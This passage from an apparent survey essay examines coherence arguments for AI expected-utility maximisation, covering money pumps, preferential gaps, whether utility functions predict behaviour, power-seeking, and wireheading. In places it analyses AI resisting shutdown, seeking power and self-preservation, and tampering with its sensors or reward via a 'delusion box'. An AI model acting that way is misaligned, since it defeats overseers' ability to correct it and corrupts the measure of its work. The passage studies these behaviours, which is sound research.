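The agent's preferences don't require it to make both trades, since they also allow it to refuse either one. Thornley suggests that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. When the trader offers A−, the agent has already turned down A, which it prefers to A−, so it keeps the album. This is consistent with its preferences, because it doesn't prefer A− to the album.

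Thornley also proves that the policy will never require the agent to act against its preferences. He assumes that its strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down A and now faces B and C. At least one of them, say B, is not worse than A, because otherwise the agent would have foreseen the problem and kept A. Suppose the policy rules out C for being worse than A. The agent can't prefer C to B, because B would then be worse than C and, by transitivity, worse than A, which it isn't.

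An agent that doesn't know which trades are coming might still end up with A−. Thornley blames that loss on the agent's ignorance rather than its preferences. This seems fair, because an agent with complete preferences can also miss a better outcome when it doesn't know what it will be offered next.

### Ruling out cycles is not enough

A commenter on Thornley's post offered to supply the missing theorem. The commenter began with the usual money pump, in which an agent with circular preferences pays a penny for each trade. If an agent had no preference between two goods, the commenter would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a cycle, since the agent would have no reason to object. This was meant to establish transitivity and completeness, and the complete class theorem would supply the rest of the proof.

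Thornley answered that the penny trades establish only acyclicity, which means that the agent's strict preferences never run in a circle. Transitivity also requires an agent that prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. An agent that instead has a gap between A and C violates transitivity without having a cycle. Such an agent also does not need to accept the commenter's swaps, because it can follow the policy of never choosing anything worse than what it has turned down.

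Other commenters looked for money pumps that would cover these cases. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. It starts with C, pays a dollar to move to B, and pays another dollar to move to A. It will then accept one dollar to go back to C, because any bonus is enough to make an indifferent agent switch. This leaves it a dollar poorer. Thornley accepted this example, but it doesn't work if the agent has a preferential gap between A and C rather than being indifferent, because a dollar may not be enough to make it prefer C.

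Another commenter suggested letting an agent with that gap choose between A and C at the start. If it chose C, the exploiter could sell it B for a penny and then A for another penny, leaving it two pennies poorer than if it had chosen A at the start. But an agent that foresaw both sales would choose A.

One participant concluded, and Thornley agreed, that an agent without complete preferences can avoid dominated strategies only if it has foresight and follows a particular policy. Unlike an expected-utility agent, such an agent needs to remember what it has turned down. This is probably a small burden for a machine that keeps records.

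### A pump with four choices

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends each of the four axioms as a requirement of rationality. He accepts that the two-trade pump is inconclusive, because the agent might refuse the second trade. His own pump uses the cautious rule that an agent should not give up a sure thing for a course of action that might lead to something worse and can't lead to anything better.

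Suppose the agent has the egg and $2. It has no preference between the egg and the album, and adding a dollar or two to either would not create one. It then faces up to four offers.

| Offer | If it accepts | If it declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Egg and $1 | Goes on to offer 2 |
| 2 | Egg alone | Goes on to offer 3 |
| 3 | Album and $1 | Goes on to offer 4 |
| 4 | Album alone | Keeps the egg and $2 |

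The agent knows all this in advance and reasons backwards from offer 4. There it might accept or decline, because it has a gap between the album alone and the egg with $2. Declining offer 3 could therefore leave it with the album alone, which is worse than the album with $1, and could not get it anything it prefers to the album with $1. Being cautious, it would accept offer 3. That makes offer 2 a choice between the egg alone and the album with $1, and it might choose either. Declining offer 1 could therefore leave it with the egg alone, which is worse than the egg with $1, and could not get it anything it prefers to the egg with $1. So it accepts offer 1 and pays $1 for an egg that it could have kept for free.

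Thornley's policy would prevent this. An agent that had turned down the album and $1 would not accept the album alone, so it could decline offer 3 and be sure of keeping the egg and $2. Similarly, it would not accept the egg alone after turning down the egg and $1, so it could decline offer 1 without risk.

Gustafsson considers a very similar policy, the Conservative Approach, under which an agent sticks to its plan unless it prefers to deviate. He agrees that his pump would fail if rationality required this policy, but denies that it does. By offer 4, the album and $1 is no longer available. The agent has no preference between the remaining options, and Gustafsson doesn't see why an option that has gone should make it irrational to accept the album alone. In his view, only the options still open should matter, and anything else is a sunk cost.

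This is a good objection to the claim that every rational agent must follow the policy. But the coherence argument is a prediction about what capable AI will do, and an AI might follow the policy because its designers built it to or because training rewarded it. Gustafsson thinks his rule of caution applies even to an agent that is certain how it will choose later. That is hard to accept here, because an agent that is certain to refuse the album alone has nothing to be cautious about, and paying a dollar for protection would be a waste.

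An agent with cyclic preferences can't avoid a money pump as easily as an agent with gaps in its preferences. To stick to a plan of refusing all trades, it would have to turn down a trade it wanted at the time, which Gustafsson considers irrational. It could instead change its preferences so that it no longer wanted the trade, but then the money pump would have given it a reason to abandon the cycle. The pressure to remove cycles is therefore stronger than the pressure to fill gaps.

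Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms also depend on completeness. His argument for transitivity assumes completeness, his argument for the version of independence that the theory needs assumes completeness and transitivity, and his argument for continuity assumes all three. If incomplete preferences are harmless, his money pumps still count against cyclic preferences and the most direct violations of independence, but they no longer support expected utility theory as a whole.

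### An agent made of several parts

Another argument for completeness is that an agent with gaps in its preferences would choose to close them. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) treats such an agent as a committee whose members each have a utility function. In its example, David and John are sharing a pizza and have three chances to swap it for a randomly chosen one. They swap only if both prefer the new pizza. Their utilities are as follows:

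| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they have a preferential gap between anchovy and each of these. If they have mushroom, John vetoes a swap for anchovy. If they have anchovy, David vetoes a swap for pepperoni. They therefore never move from mushroom to anchovy and then to pepperoni, even though both would end up better off.

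John and David could fix this by signing a contract before the offers begin. Under the contract, John gives up his veto on moving from mushroom to anchovy with some probability, and David gives up his veto on moving from anchovy to pepperoni with some other probability. They choose the two probabilities so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. The only overall effect is that they sometimes get pepperoni when they would otherwise have had mushroom. If this happens 10% of the time, each gains 0.1 units of utility on average. When both give up their vetoes, the pair has a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

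Wentworth and Lorell infer that systems with gaps like these will tend to commit themselves to more complete preferences. Wentworth had earlier argued the opposite, that a market of traders could lack a utility function and still be impossible to exploit. He changed his mind because his earlier model had allowed the traders to exchange goods but not to make contracts.

Wentworth and Lorell point out several weaknesses in their argument. It assumes that David and John think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, which would make sense if a designer or a training process set a system's preferences in advance. It also assumes that they expect the same offers. If they didn't, there might be no such contract that both found attractive, although they might gain by betting with each other.

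Thornley replied that the veto rule causes the loss, not the gaps. He proposed the Caprice Rule, under which an agent rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good according to all of its utility functions and better according to at least one, and chooses freely among the rest. If David and John knew that an offer of pepperoni was coming, they would accept anchovy to get it, and the contract would add nothing. If they could not look ahead, they would miss the pepperoni without knowing it and would have no reason to change their preferences.

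Wentworth answered that an agent can think ahead without knowing which offers it will get. Thornley treats an uncertain future as a gamble. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the pair will next be offered pepperoni, which they would accept. Swapping mushroom for anchovy is then an even gamble between pepperoni and anchovy. They might prefer that gamble to mushroom, prefer mushroom to the gamble, or have a preferential gap between the two. In each case they can choose without following a dominated strategy.

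Completing an agent's preferences in advance doesn't always help, even if the agent is short-sighted. Suppose an agent chooses the egg with probability p and otherwise chooses the album. Half the time, choosing the album would have led to an offer of the egg plus a dollar, and the other half, choosing the egg would have led to an offer of the album plus a dollar. The probability that the agent misses the chance to get its chosen item plus a dollar is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 for every value of p. A designer who made the agent always choose the egg would gain nothing unless one kind of offer was more common.

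Thornley's replies show that an agent with enough foresight can keep its gaps without losing anything. But he concedes that it might have no reason to keep them, whereas Gandhi has a reason to refuse the pill. If the agent with the egg and the album came to prefer the album, it would choose the album every time, which by its present standards is no worse than what it does now. The usual reason for an agent to preserve its goals may therefore not apply to its gaps.

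### Whether gaps close over time

The policy that protects an agent with gaps in its preferences could also, after many choices, make it behave as if its preferences were complete. Suppose the agent gives up the egg and a dollar for the album, and then someone unexpectedly offers it the egg alone for the album. Under the policy, it keeps the album however often it gets this offer, just as if it preferred the album to the egg.

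Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, calls this effect trammelling and works out how far it can go. His agents follow a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent considers the plans that are still open and acceptable by its present preferences, then picks any of them that was not worse than another such plan at an earlier point. He proves that an agent can use this rule to avoid accepting a foreseeable sure loss or passing up a foreseeable sure gain, both when it knows which choices are coming and when it has only probabilities. Its preferences don't have to be transitive, as long as no cycle of options, each at least as good as the next, contains a strict preference.

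How much trammelling occurs depends on what the agent can foresee. Petersen argues that none occurs if the agent knows which choices might come up. His example is a hungry, thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, because it is carrying out a plan. But it picked that plan arbitrarily, so this doesn't mean that it prefers hay.

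An agent may also face choices that it had not imagined. Petersen proved that if these involve only options it already knew about, its choices remain as arbitrary as before. If new options appear, some gaps can close in practice, as with the unexpected offer of the egg. But suppose we can sort all the options into classes, so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. Then, however many unexpected choices the agent faces, the number of options between which it chooses arbitrarily will never fall below the number of classes.

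In a comment on Petersen's post, Wentworth objected that the post defines trammelling in the wrong way. An agent that picks a plan arbitrarily at the start and then follows it will act from then on as if it had complete preferences. Incomplete preferences may therefore not help someone who wants to be able to shut an AI down, because the AI might arbitrarily pick a plan that involves staying on and then stop people from using its off switch. This objection doesn't affect the proof that agents with gaps in their preferences can avoid losses, but it does mean that having gaps at the outset may not produce the behaviour people want later.

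### Continuity

Even an agent with complete preferences can avoid sure losses without maximising expected utility. Suppose someone prefers two candy bars to one, prefers one candy bar to sudden death, and will not accept any risk of death for a second bar. These preferences violate continuity. Gustafsson shows that such a person would pay some fixed price, such as a penny, to remove a risk of death, whether that risk is 1%, one in a million or one in a trillion. This isn't a sure loss, because the penny always has some chance of saving the person's life, though paying a fixed price for an ever-smaller benefit may seem foolish. Gustafsson therefore calls this only "almost" a money-pump argument.

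He also mentions a rule that violates continuity but satisfies the other three axioms. An agent following this rule compares gambles by their chance of the worst outcome, and considers the next-worst outcome only to break a tie. No series of trades can leave the agent with a sure loss, yet no utility function represents its preferences over gambles. So the first premise of the coherence argument is false as it stands, even if we grant completeness.

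The philosopher Adam Bales agrees that nobody has found a sure-loss argument for continuity. He also doubts that a capable AI would avoid paying a fixed price for an ever-smaller benefit. For example, an AI that considered the suffering of infinitely many people infinitely bad might pay some fixed amount to reduce the chance of this, however slightly. It would not have to hand £100 to every stranger who promised infinite benefits, because the stranger would probably be lying and the AI would probably find a better way to use the money for the same goal.

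Bales suggests keeping continuity as a simplifying assumption or using a model that doesn't assume it. Gustafsson thinks his argument is still convincing for agents that don't regard any outcome as infinitely better than another. Violations of continuity may therefore matter little for an AI with ordinary commercial goals.

### Independence

The case for independence is stronger. Yudkowsky's switch example may fail against an agent with foresight, but Gustafsson gives a version that works even then. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, but prefers a ticket that gives B on heads and C on tails to one that gives A on heads and C on tails. It has the B-or-C ticket and can pay a penny before the coin toss to make the ticket final. If it doesn't pay and the coin lands heads, it can swap B for A.

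The agent knows it would accept that offer, because it prefers A to B. If it didn't pay, it would end up with A on heads and C on tails, which it likes less than its present ticket, so it pays the penny. But it could have kept the same ticket for free by refusing both offers, so it is a penny worse off whichever way the coin lands. It could avoid this loss by resolving in advance to refuse the swap, but when the time came it would have to refuse something it wanted. Thornley's policy doesn't help, because this agent strictly prefers A to B rather than having a gap between them.

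Some writers still consider independence the weakest of the four axioms. *On The Independence Axiom* describes the other three as relatively uncontroversial and says independence contributes most to the theory's structure. *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational* (Garrabrant, 2022) rejects independence and defends agents that sometimes strictly prefer a lottery to each of its possible outcomes. An expected-utility agent never has such a preference.

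Suppose an agent must give a prize to one of two people and ranks its options by multiplying the two people's expected utilities. Giving the prize to either person scores 1 × 0 = 0. Tossing a coin gives each an expected utility of 0.5 and scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the agent prefers the coin toss. Independence rules out this preference, because it implies that a mixture of two equally good options is no better than either.

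A possible reply is to describe the outcomes in more detail. Gustafsson discusses a mother who has one treat and two children and would rather toss a coin than choose a child herself. If she cares about fairness, then a child getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from the same child getting it through favouritism. Once the outcomes include this difference, a utility function can represent her preferences. The same reply might work for Garrabrant's agent, but redescribing outcomes so freely makes it harder to say what would violate the theory.

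### Whether a capable AI would remove every weakness

The rest of the coherence argument holds that pressure to perform well will stop a capable AI from using dominated strategies. Bales replies that nobody loses anything from a hypothetical money pump. Suppose an AI had cyclic preferences about some rare minerals. Someone could exploit the AI only if they knew about the cycle, wanted to take advantage of it, and had the minerals to trade.

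Consistent preferences also give an agent only limited protection against losing money. People lose money more often through fraud, threats or dealing with someone who knows more than they do than through inconsistent preferences, and expected-utility agents can lose money in these ways too. A company that wanted its AI to lose less money might do better to teach it about financial markets than to remove every inconsistency from its preferences.

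Full consistency also takes a lot of computation. An agent that describes the world using just 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion combinations to consider. Bales draws on arguments from cognitive science that maximising expected utility is intractable for an agent that describes the world in fine detail. An agent that only acts as if it had done the calculation faces the same difficulty, because to always choose correctly it would somehow have to solve the same problem. It could use a coarser description or approximate, but then it would miss some details or make some mistakes.

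Gustafsson points out that an agent with complete preferences needs only a method for ranking any pair of options that comes up. It doesn't need to store every ranking, just as a calculator can add numbers without storing every sum. This deals with the memory problem, but the method could still take too long to run.

Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to repair its weaknesses, but Bales describes a case in which it might not want to. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing a successor. To remove the cycle, it has to drop or reverse one of these preferences. If it gives the successor a preference for A over C, the successor will pay to swap C for A. The original AI prefers C to A, so it would see the successor as paying to become worse off.

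Bales also considers institutions that have survived strong competition. Suppose a company board has to choose between plans X, Y and Z. From best to worst, Alice ranks them Z, X, Y; Bob ranks them X, Y, Z; and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y (Alice and Bob), Y to Z (Bob and Carol) and Z to X (Carol and Alice). Each member has consistent preferences, but the board's preferences are cyclic. Many company boards nevertheless vote by majority, presumably because cycles rarely do much harm or because voting has benefits that outweigh the harm.

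Bales treats this evidence as suggestive rather than decisive. A board controls its own agenda, so an outsider can't keep offering it trades until it ends up back where it started. An AI that responded in the same way to millions of strangers might be easier to exploit.

*Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) concludes that the argument from exploitation has little force, and that people often rely on it instead of asking more practical questions, such as which kinds of AI are easiest to train and most competitive to deploy. Bales thinks a weaker version of the argument still holds: pressure to perform well pushes AI towards consistency, mostly in situations it meets often and where someone could really exploit it. An AI that negotiates prices all day would probably soon lose any cyclic preferences about prices, but its preferences about situations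 it never encounters could remain cyclic or incomplete.

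## Whether calling an AI a utility maximiser predicts its behaviour

Suppose the coherence argument succeeded, and every sufficiently capable AI acted as if it were maximising expected utility. Some critics think we would still have learned nothing about what such an AI would do, because any behaviour maximises some utility function.

### A utility function for any behaviour

Everitt and colleagues give a simple way to construct the function. Take any policy π, and define the utility at each step t as

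u = 1 if the action at step t is the one that π picks, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π gets the highest possible utility at every step, so π is the best policy for this function.

A robot that lies on the floor and twitches its limbs in an order fixed by its program can be described as a perfect utility maximiser. We can write a utility function that gives 1 for each twitch the program dictates and 0 for any other. With a discount factor of 0.9, the most utility any agent could get from this function is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and the robot gets all of it. A wrong twitch at the third step would reduce the total by 0.81. But we have to know how the robot twitches before we can write the function down, so the function can't help us predict the next twitch.

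Bales makes a similar point about the agent that pays a penny for each swap from apple to banana to carrot and back to apple. Its preferences seem circular, but it may prefer a banana to an apple at time 1, a carrot to a banana at time 2, and an apple to a carrot at time 3. If a banana at time 1 is a different good from a banana at time 2, the preferences are not circular, and a utility function can explain every trade.

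Limiting the utility function would not be enough to predict an agent's behaviour if we could still attribute any beliefs to the agent. For example, if someone leaves their umbrella at home on a wet day, we could say that they want to stay dry but believe that umbrellas attract rain.

### What this means for power-seeking

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this objection in a 2018 post, "Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior". He was replying to the idea that a capable AI will be dangerous because it will be coherent. The danger comes from goal-directed behaviour, such as gathering resources and overcoming obstacles to bring something about. The twitching robot does none of this, although it maximises a utility function. More factories would help an AI that wanted to make as many paperclips as possible, but they wouldn't help the robot twitch in its usual order.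 The case for fearing power-seeking AI therefore depends on a further assumption about which utility functions an AI is likely to have.

A defender of coherence arguments can reply that we often know enough to fill this gap. For example, a bacterium swimming in search of food has limited energy. If we assume that it has no preference about how it uses that energy except as a means to food, we can say that some ways of swimming are wasteful. Shah accepts that coherence arguments have content once we add assumptions like these. His objection is to arguments that assume only that the AI is intelligent.

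### Scoring states of the world

The function for the twitching robot scores actions, so an obvious fix is to let utilities depend only on the state of the world at a given moment. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, considers a traveller who pays $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, and back to San Francisco. The traveller may simply enjoy round trips if utilities can attach to whole histories, but has wasted $150 if they attach only to being in a particular city. With this restriction, we can predict that a coherent AI won't pay to go round in circles.

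But the restriction also excludes some ordinary goals. Suppose an author wants at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. No snapshot of the world would show whether she had succeeded, because the records of earlier readers might be missing or false. Many moral rules also depend on the past. For example, whether someone has kept a promise depends on what they said earlier.

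The traveller also never returns to exactly the same state. They are slightly older, perhaps sunburned, and remember the journey. If these differences can affect utility, even a utility function over states can justify the trip. No coherence theorem requires an AI to ignore the differences that people don't usually care about, so we would need separate evidence about which ones matter to it.

Ngo concluded that it would be better to ask how goal-directed an AI is, and to admit that the answer is partly subjective. Ngo later lost confidence in the post's exact definitions of coherence, but not in its main point.

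### Random goals and power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, works out what we could predict about an AI if its utilities depended only on final outcomes and we had no idea which outcomes it preferred. He represents this ignorance with a randomly generated utility function. Every outcome is equally likely to get a high utility, and any pattern of utilities is possible except one that makes the agent indifferent between all the outcomes. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of gambles between them.

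Suppose one door leads to outcome A, and another lets the agent choose between A, B and C. If each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, there is a 2/3 chance that its favourite is B or C, in which case it takes the second door. If its favourite is A, both doors are equally good, so it tosses a coin. It therefore takes the second door with probability 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6.

Tarsney proves that if one option offers everything another does and more, a random agent is always more likely to choose the first. If an option widens the agent's range in every direction, as extra money might, the agent will choose it with probability 1, even at a small enough risk of a bad outcome. This gives most agents a reason to survive, because a surviving agent could usually get the same result as a destroyed one by doing nothing.

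But most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. An agent can either rule out one outcome and get a 1/3 chance of each of the others, or raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2 and get a 1/6 chance of each of the others. The table shows the best expected utility that two kinds of agent can get from each option.

| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Raise the chance of one outcome |
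|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent mainly wants to avoid a disaster, and the second mainly wants a better chance of the one thing it likes. Unless we know which kind of agent we have, we can't say which option it is more likely to choose. Tarsney uses cases like this to prove that no complete ranking of options by power could predict the choices of random agents.

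The prediction is stronger for an AI that has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Both agents in the table would want that power unless trying to get it would set back their goals a lot, or they expected to do very well without it. Tarsney thinks we might learn relatively little from his results about a world where many powerful groups compete.

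To apply these results to a real AI, we would need evidence about what power it could get, what it would have to give up to get it, and how far its goals are from random. Companies train AI to have some goals and not others, and may train it specifically not to seek power. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems have random goals. He also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, and doubts that the argument from sure losses can establish this.

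### Simple functions and trained goals

Another repair is to expect an AI's utility function to be simple. Bales suggests this might be plausible because simple functions take less computation to use. Suppose we have watched a delivery robot take the shortest route fifty times. A function that rewards short routes predicts that the robot will also take the shortest route in a new town. A function that just lists the robot's past turns fits the evidence equally well but predicts nothing about the new town.

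Preferring simple functions doesn't always leave just one, because a function that rewards short journey times may also fit all fifty trips. To tell the two apart, we would have to watch the robot when traffic blocked the shortest route. A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* adds that a rule against complicated functions would exclude human values. Some simple functions are also harmless, such as "twitch once a second", which is much shorter than any instruction about running a company. So even good evidence that training favours simple goals would not show that it favours dangerous ones.

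We could instead try to infer an AI's likely goals from how people train it. If a company rewards an AI for getting people to click on advertisements, we might predict that it will seek clicks in new situations too. To test this, researchers would need situations where getting clicks conflicted with other things that accompanied clicks in training, such as showing people products they liked. The AI might have learned to pursue one of those instead, as Levine's warning about training suggests.

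Predicting whether an AI will seek power requires knowing the scope of its goal as well as its subject. Bales imagines a utility function that gives one unit for every game of chess won, with no limit on when, where or how many. Like Omohundro's chess-playing robot, an AI with this function would have a reason to avoid being unplugged and to gather resources. An ordinary chess program plays better than any person, but it only scores positions on a board, so it has no such reason.

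### Coherence as a push towards goals

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that any behaviour could be coherent but argues that coherence can still be useful for prediction, because it only has to make some behaviour more likely. Grace also argues that an agent's coherence depends on its actual preferences and beliefs, not only on whether an observer can invent a utility function that fits its actions.

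In one of her examples, an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and later takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership that is no better than the $5 one. Suppose the assistant wants its user to have a good membership and to save money, but weighs these aims differently from one decision to the next. Then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change, even though an observer could say that it wanted exactly this sequence of purchases.

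Grace expects an agent that becomes more coherent to keep most of its aims. An agent that sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting to ride a dolphin. It will then waste less and so pursue its original aims more effectively. Grace thinks few agents would become coherent by turning into something like the twitching robot.

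This seems right for agents that have preferences in Grace's sense, but it's hard to tell which systems do. If we can identify an AI's preferences only from its behaviour, we can again explain anything it does by choosing suitable preferences. To test Grace's claim, researchers would need an independent way to find conflicts inside an AI and then check whether training or self-correction removed them. Grace admits that nobody knows how strong the push is. People still choose inconsistently in Allais's example after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution.

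### Measuring goal-directedness

A testable version of the claim has to name a goal and say how well it should predict behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, developed a measure that does this. In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese, and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The measure compares two ways of predicting its moves. One assumes that the mouse is pursuing cheese with whatever level of skill fits best, and the other gives each direction a probability of 1/2. The score is the average difference in the logarithm of the probability they give to the mouse's actual move:

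0.8 × ln(0.8) + 0.2 × ln(0.2) − ln(0.5) ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because the measure detects any systematic relation to the cheese, not only attraction. Doubling the utility of cheese doesn't change the score.

If researchers don't know the goal, they have to supply a set of candidate utility functions, and the measure uses whichever one best predicts the behaviour. The triviality objection then applies to the choice of candidates. If they included the function that rewards the twitching robot's exact sequence of twitches, the robot would get the highest possible score. A high score is therefore informative only if the researchers limited the candidates in advance or tested the best-predicting function on new behaviour.

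Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its behaviour in the maze fits all three. Calculating the measure also becomes intractable when several agents respond to one another. They conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. This is a good reason not to treat a score as proof that an AI has a particular goal, but the model's predictions can still be tested. For instance, swapping the cheese for bread would help show whether the mouse wanted cheese or just food.

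An AI may also fail to achieve a goal because it lacks the ability. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method from Tom Everitt and others that measures an agent's abilities on separate tasks, works out the best the agent could do with those abilities, and compares this with its actual performance. A weak agent that does everything it can would count as more goal-directed than a strong one that barely tries.

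In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) generated 10,000 small artificial environments, each with ten states and four actions. In half of them they computed the best policy for a randomly chosen reward, and in the rest they picked a policy at random. They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. The most useful clue was whether a policy chose actions that left the agent where it was. The reward-seeking policies did this less often and tended to reach states that offered more choices of where to go next, as theories of power-seeking predict. This result supports the prediction for agents known to be maximising a reward in a toy world, but it doesn't show that other AI systems are such agents.

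Xu and Rivera also trained classifiers on the internal activity of a language model, Llama 2. The classifiers could often distinguish versions scored during training on every token (a word or piece of a word) from versions scored on only a few. Xu and Rivera treat scoring on only a few tokens as a rough stand-in for goal-directedness, but a classifier could detect differences left by training without detecting a goal.

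In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate a grid to a goal and compared its moves with the best possible ones. They also examined its internal activity and found a rough map of the grid, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Such evidence could help explain a wrong turn. If the map puts the goal in the wrong corner and the model moves to that corner, it is probably pursuing the goal but mistaken about the goal's location.

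## Whether a utility function can keep referring to the intended things

A utility function's code can stay the same while the things it rewards change. Suppose a cleaning robot gets a utility of 1 whenever its camera shows a clean floor. As long as cleaning is the only way to get that picture, the function rewards what its designers intended. If the robot discovers that it can tape a photograph of a clean floor over the lens, the same code rewards it for doing that. Another problem can arise if an agent learns that the things its utility function refers to don't exist.

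### Agents that control their own inputs

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined giving agents similar to AIXI a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's sensors. The agent programs the box, which can pass observations through unchanged or replace them with anything the agent likes. They asked which of four kinds of agent would use the box to deceive themselves.

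A reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. At first it may not be sure that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to this, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, which generously assumes perfect rewards if there is no box. The first value is higher when

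P > 1 / (2 − r).

With r = 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time it is 67% sure that the box exists. With r = 0.9, it may wait until it is 91% sure. The agent can become as close to certain as necessary by exploring, so doing well honestly delays the switch but doesn't prevent it.

A goal-seeking agent gets utility once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and this utility halves with every step of delay. Suppose reaching the goal takes ten steps, but a box that fakes the agent's observations could satisfy the utility function in three. The box saves seven steps, which makes success 2⁷ = 128 times as valuable. The agent will therefore try the box even if it thinks there is only a 1% chance that the box exists.

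A prediction-seeking agent gets utility for each observation it predicts correctly. The real world is complicated, so the agent would make many mistakes while learning to predict it. A box that shows only zeros is easy to predict, so the agent switches to observing the box once it believes the box exists.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. It tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can, and it can't learn anything about the world outside from a box whose output it programmed. Ring and Orseau conclude that this kind of agent may be the best basis for general AI. But people mostly want machines to do things other than learn, and an agent that valued only knowledge might run harmful experiments.

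Researchers call this behaviour self-delusion or wireheading, after rats that neglected food to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres. Ring and Orseau's arguments are not full proofs, but they don't depend on the details of AIXI.

A self-deluding agent may not be harmless if its environment can alter its program, even if it needs nothing else from the outside world. Ring and Orseau also considered such environments. A reinforcement learner that gets perfect rewards from the box can lose them only if its program changes. In the simple case they analysed, the best such agent behaves exactly like one whose only goal is to keep its own code intact. It can still watch for threats because it has to fake only the reward, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations and can no longer see the real environment.

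### Scoring a model of the world

All three self-deluding agents have utility functions that depend on their observations. Hibbard's alternative, introduced earlier, averages utility over the hidden states of a model that the agent learns. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, describes how this would work:

1. During a training period, the agent explores and searches for a model. It scores each candidate program by multiplying the probability that the program would produce the agent's history by a prior probability, which is higher for shorter programs.
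2. The agent matches its designers' specifications to parts of this model. The designers can't refer directly to the model's variables, because the model doesn't exist when they write the utility function. They might instead supply John Smith's name, address and photograph, along with a description of good health.
3. The agent then starts using its mature utility function, which might be 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise.

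One of Hibbard's examples amounts to betting on a switch. Every fourth step, the switch is set to on or off at random, and otherwise it stays where it was. The agent gets a utility of 1 when it correctly bets on the switch's next position. If it watches the switch, it can be right on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, for an average of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. If it permanently covers its view with a delusion box, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5, so it leaves the box alone. An agent that got utility when its bet matched what it *saw* could instead make the box show whatever it had bet on and score 1 every time.

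Hibbard compares this to his concern for his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he is content because he believes they are resting in the kitchen. He has a reason to avoid delusions that would stop him from knowing how they are.

The repair depends on several assumptions about the environment. The designers must know something about it in advance to write a specification. The specification might match nothing in the learned model, in which case the agent fails or keeps looking, or it might match several things. The environment must also be partly random. If the switch never moved, an agent that knew the switch's position would lose nothing by covering its sensors. This last condition is easy to meet in the physical world, but the others are harder.

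The model also has to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots themselves trying to dry their hair. Hibbard's evidence is two small examples, so it shows that an agent with a learned model can avoid self-delusion, not that every such agent will.

### When the agent adopts a better model

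Hibbard wants the agent to keep learning after its training period. In his later design, the agent periodically learns a new model, perhaps at every step. Each new model may have different hidden states, so the agent has to attach its utility function to them again.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) studies what happens when an agent changes its model of the world and its utility function is difficult to carry over to the new one. An agent's ontology is the set of states and objects in its model. Suppose an agent is meant to keep a room at a certain temperature, and its utility function defines temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then replaces classical physics with quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined. This causes an ontological crisis, because the utility function may not be defined for any state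 of the new model.

AIXI does not have this problem, because it can recognise its reward signal whatever it comes to believe about the world, but it would use a delusion box.

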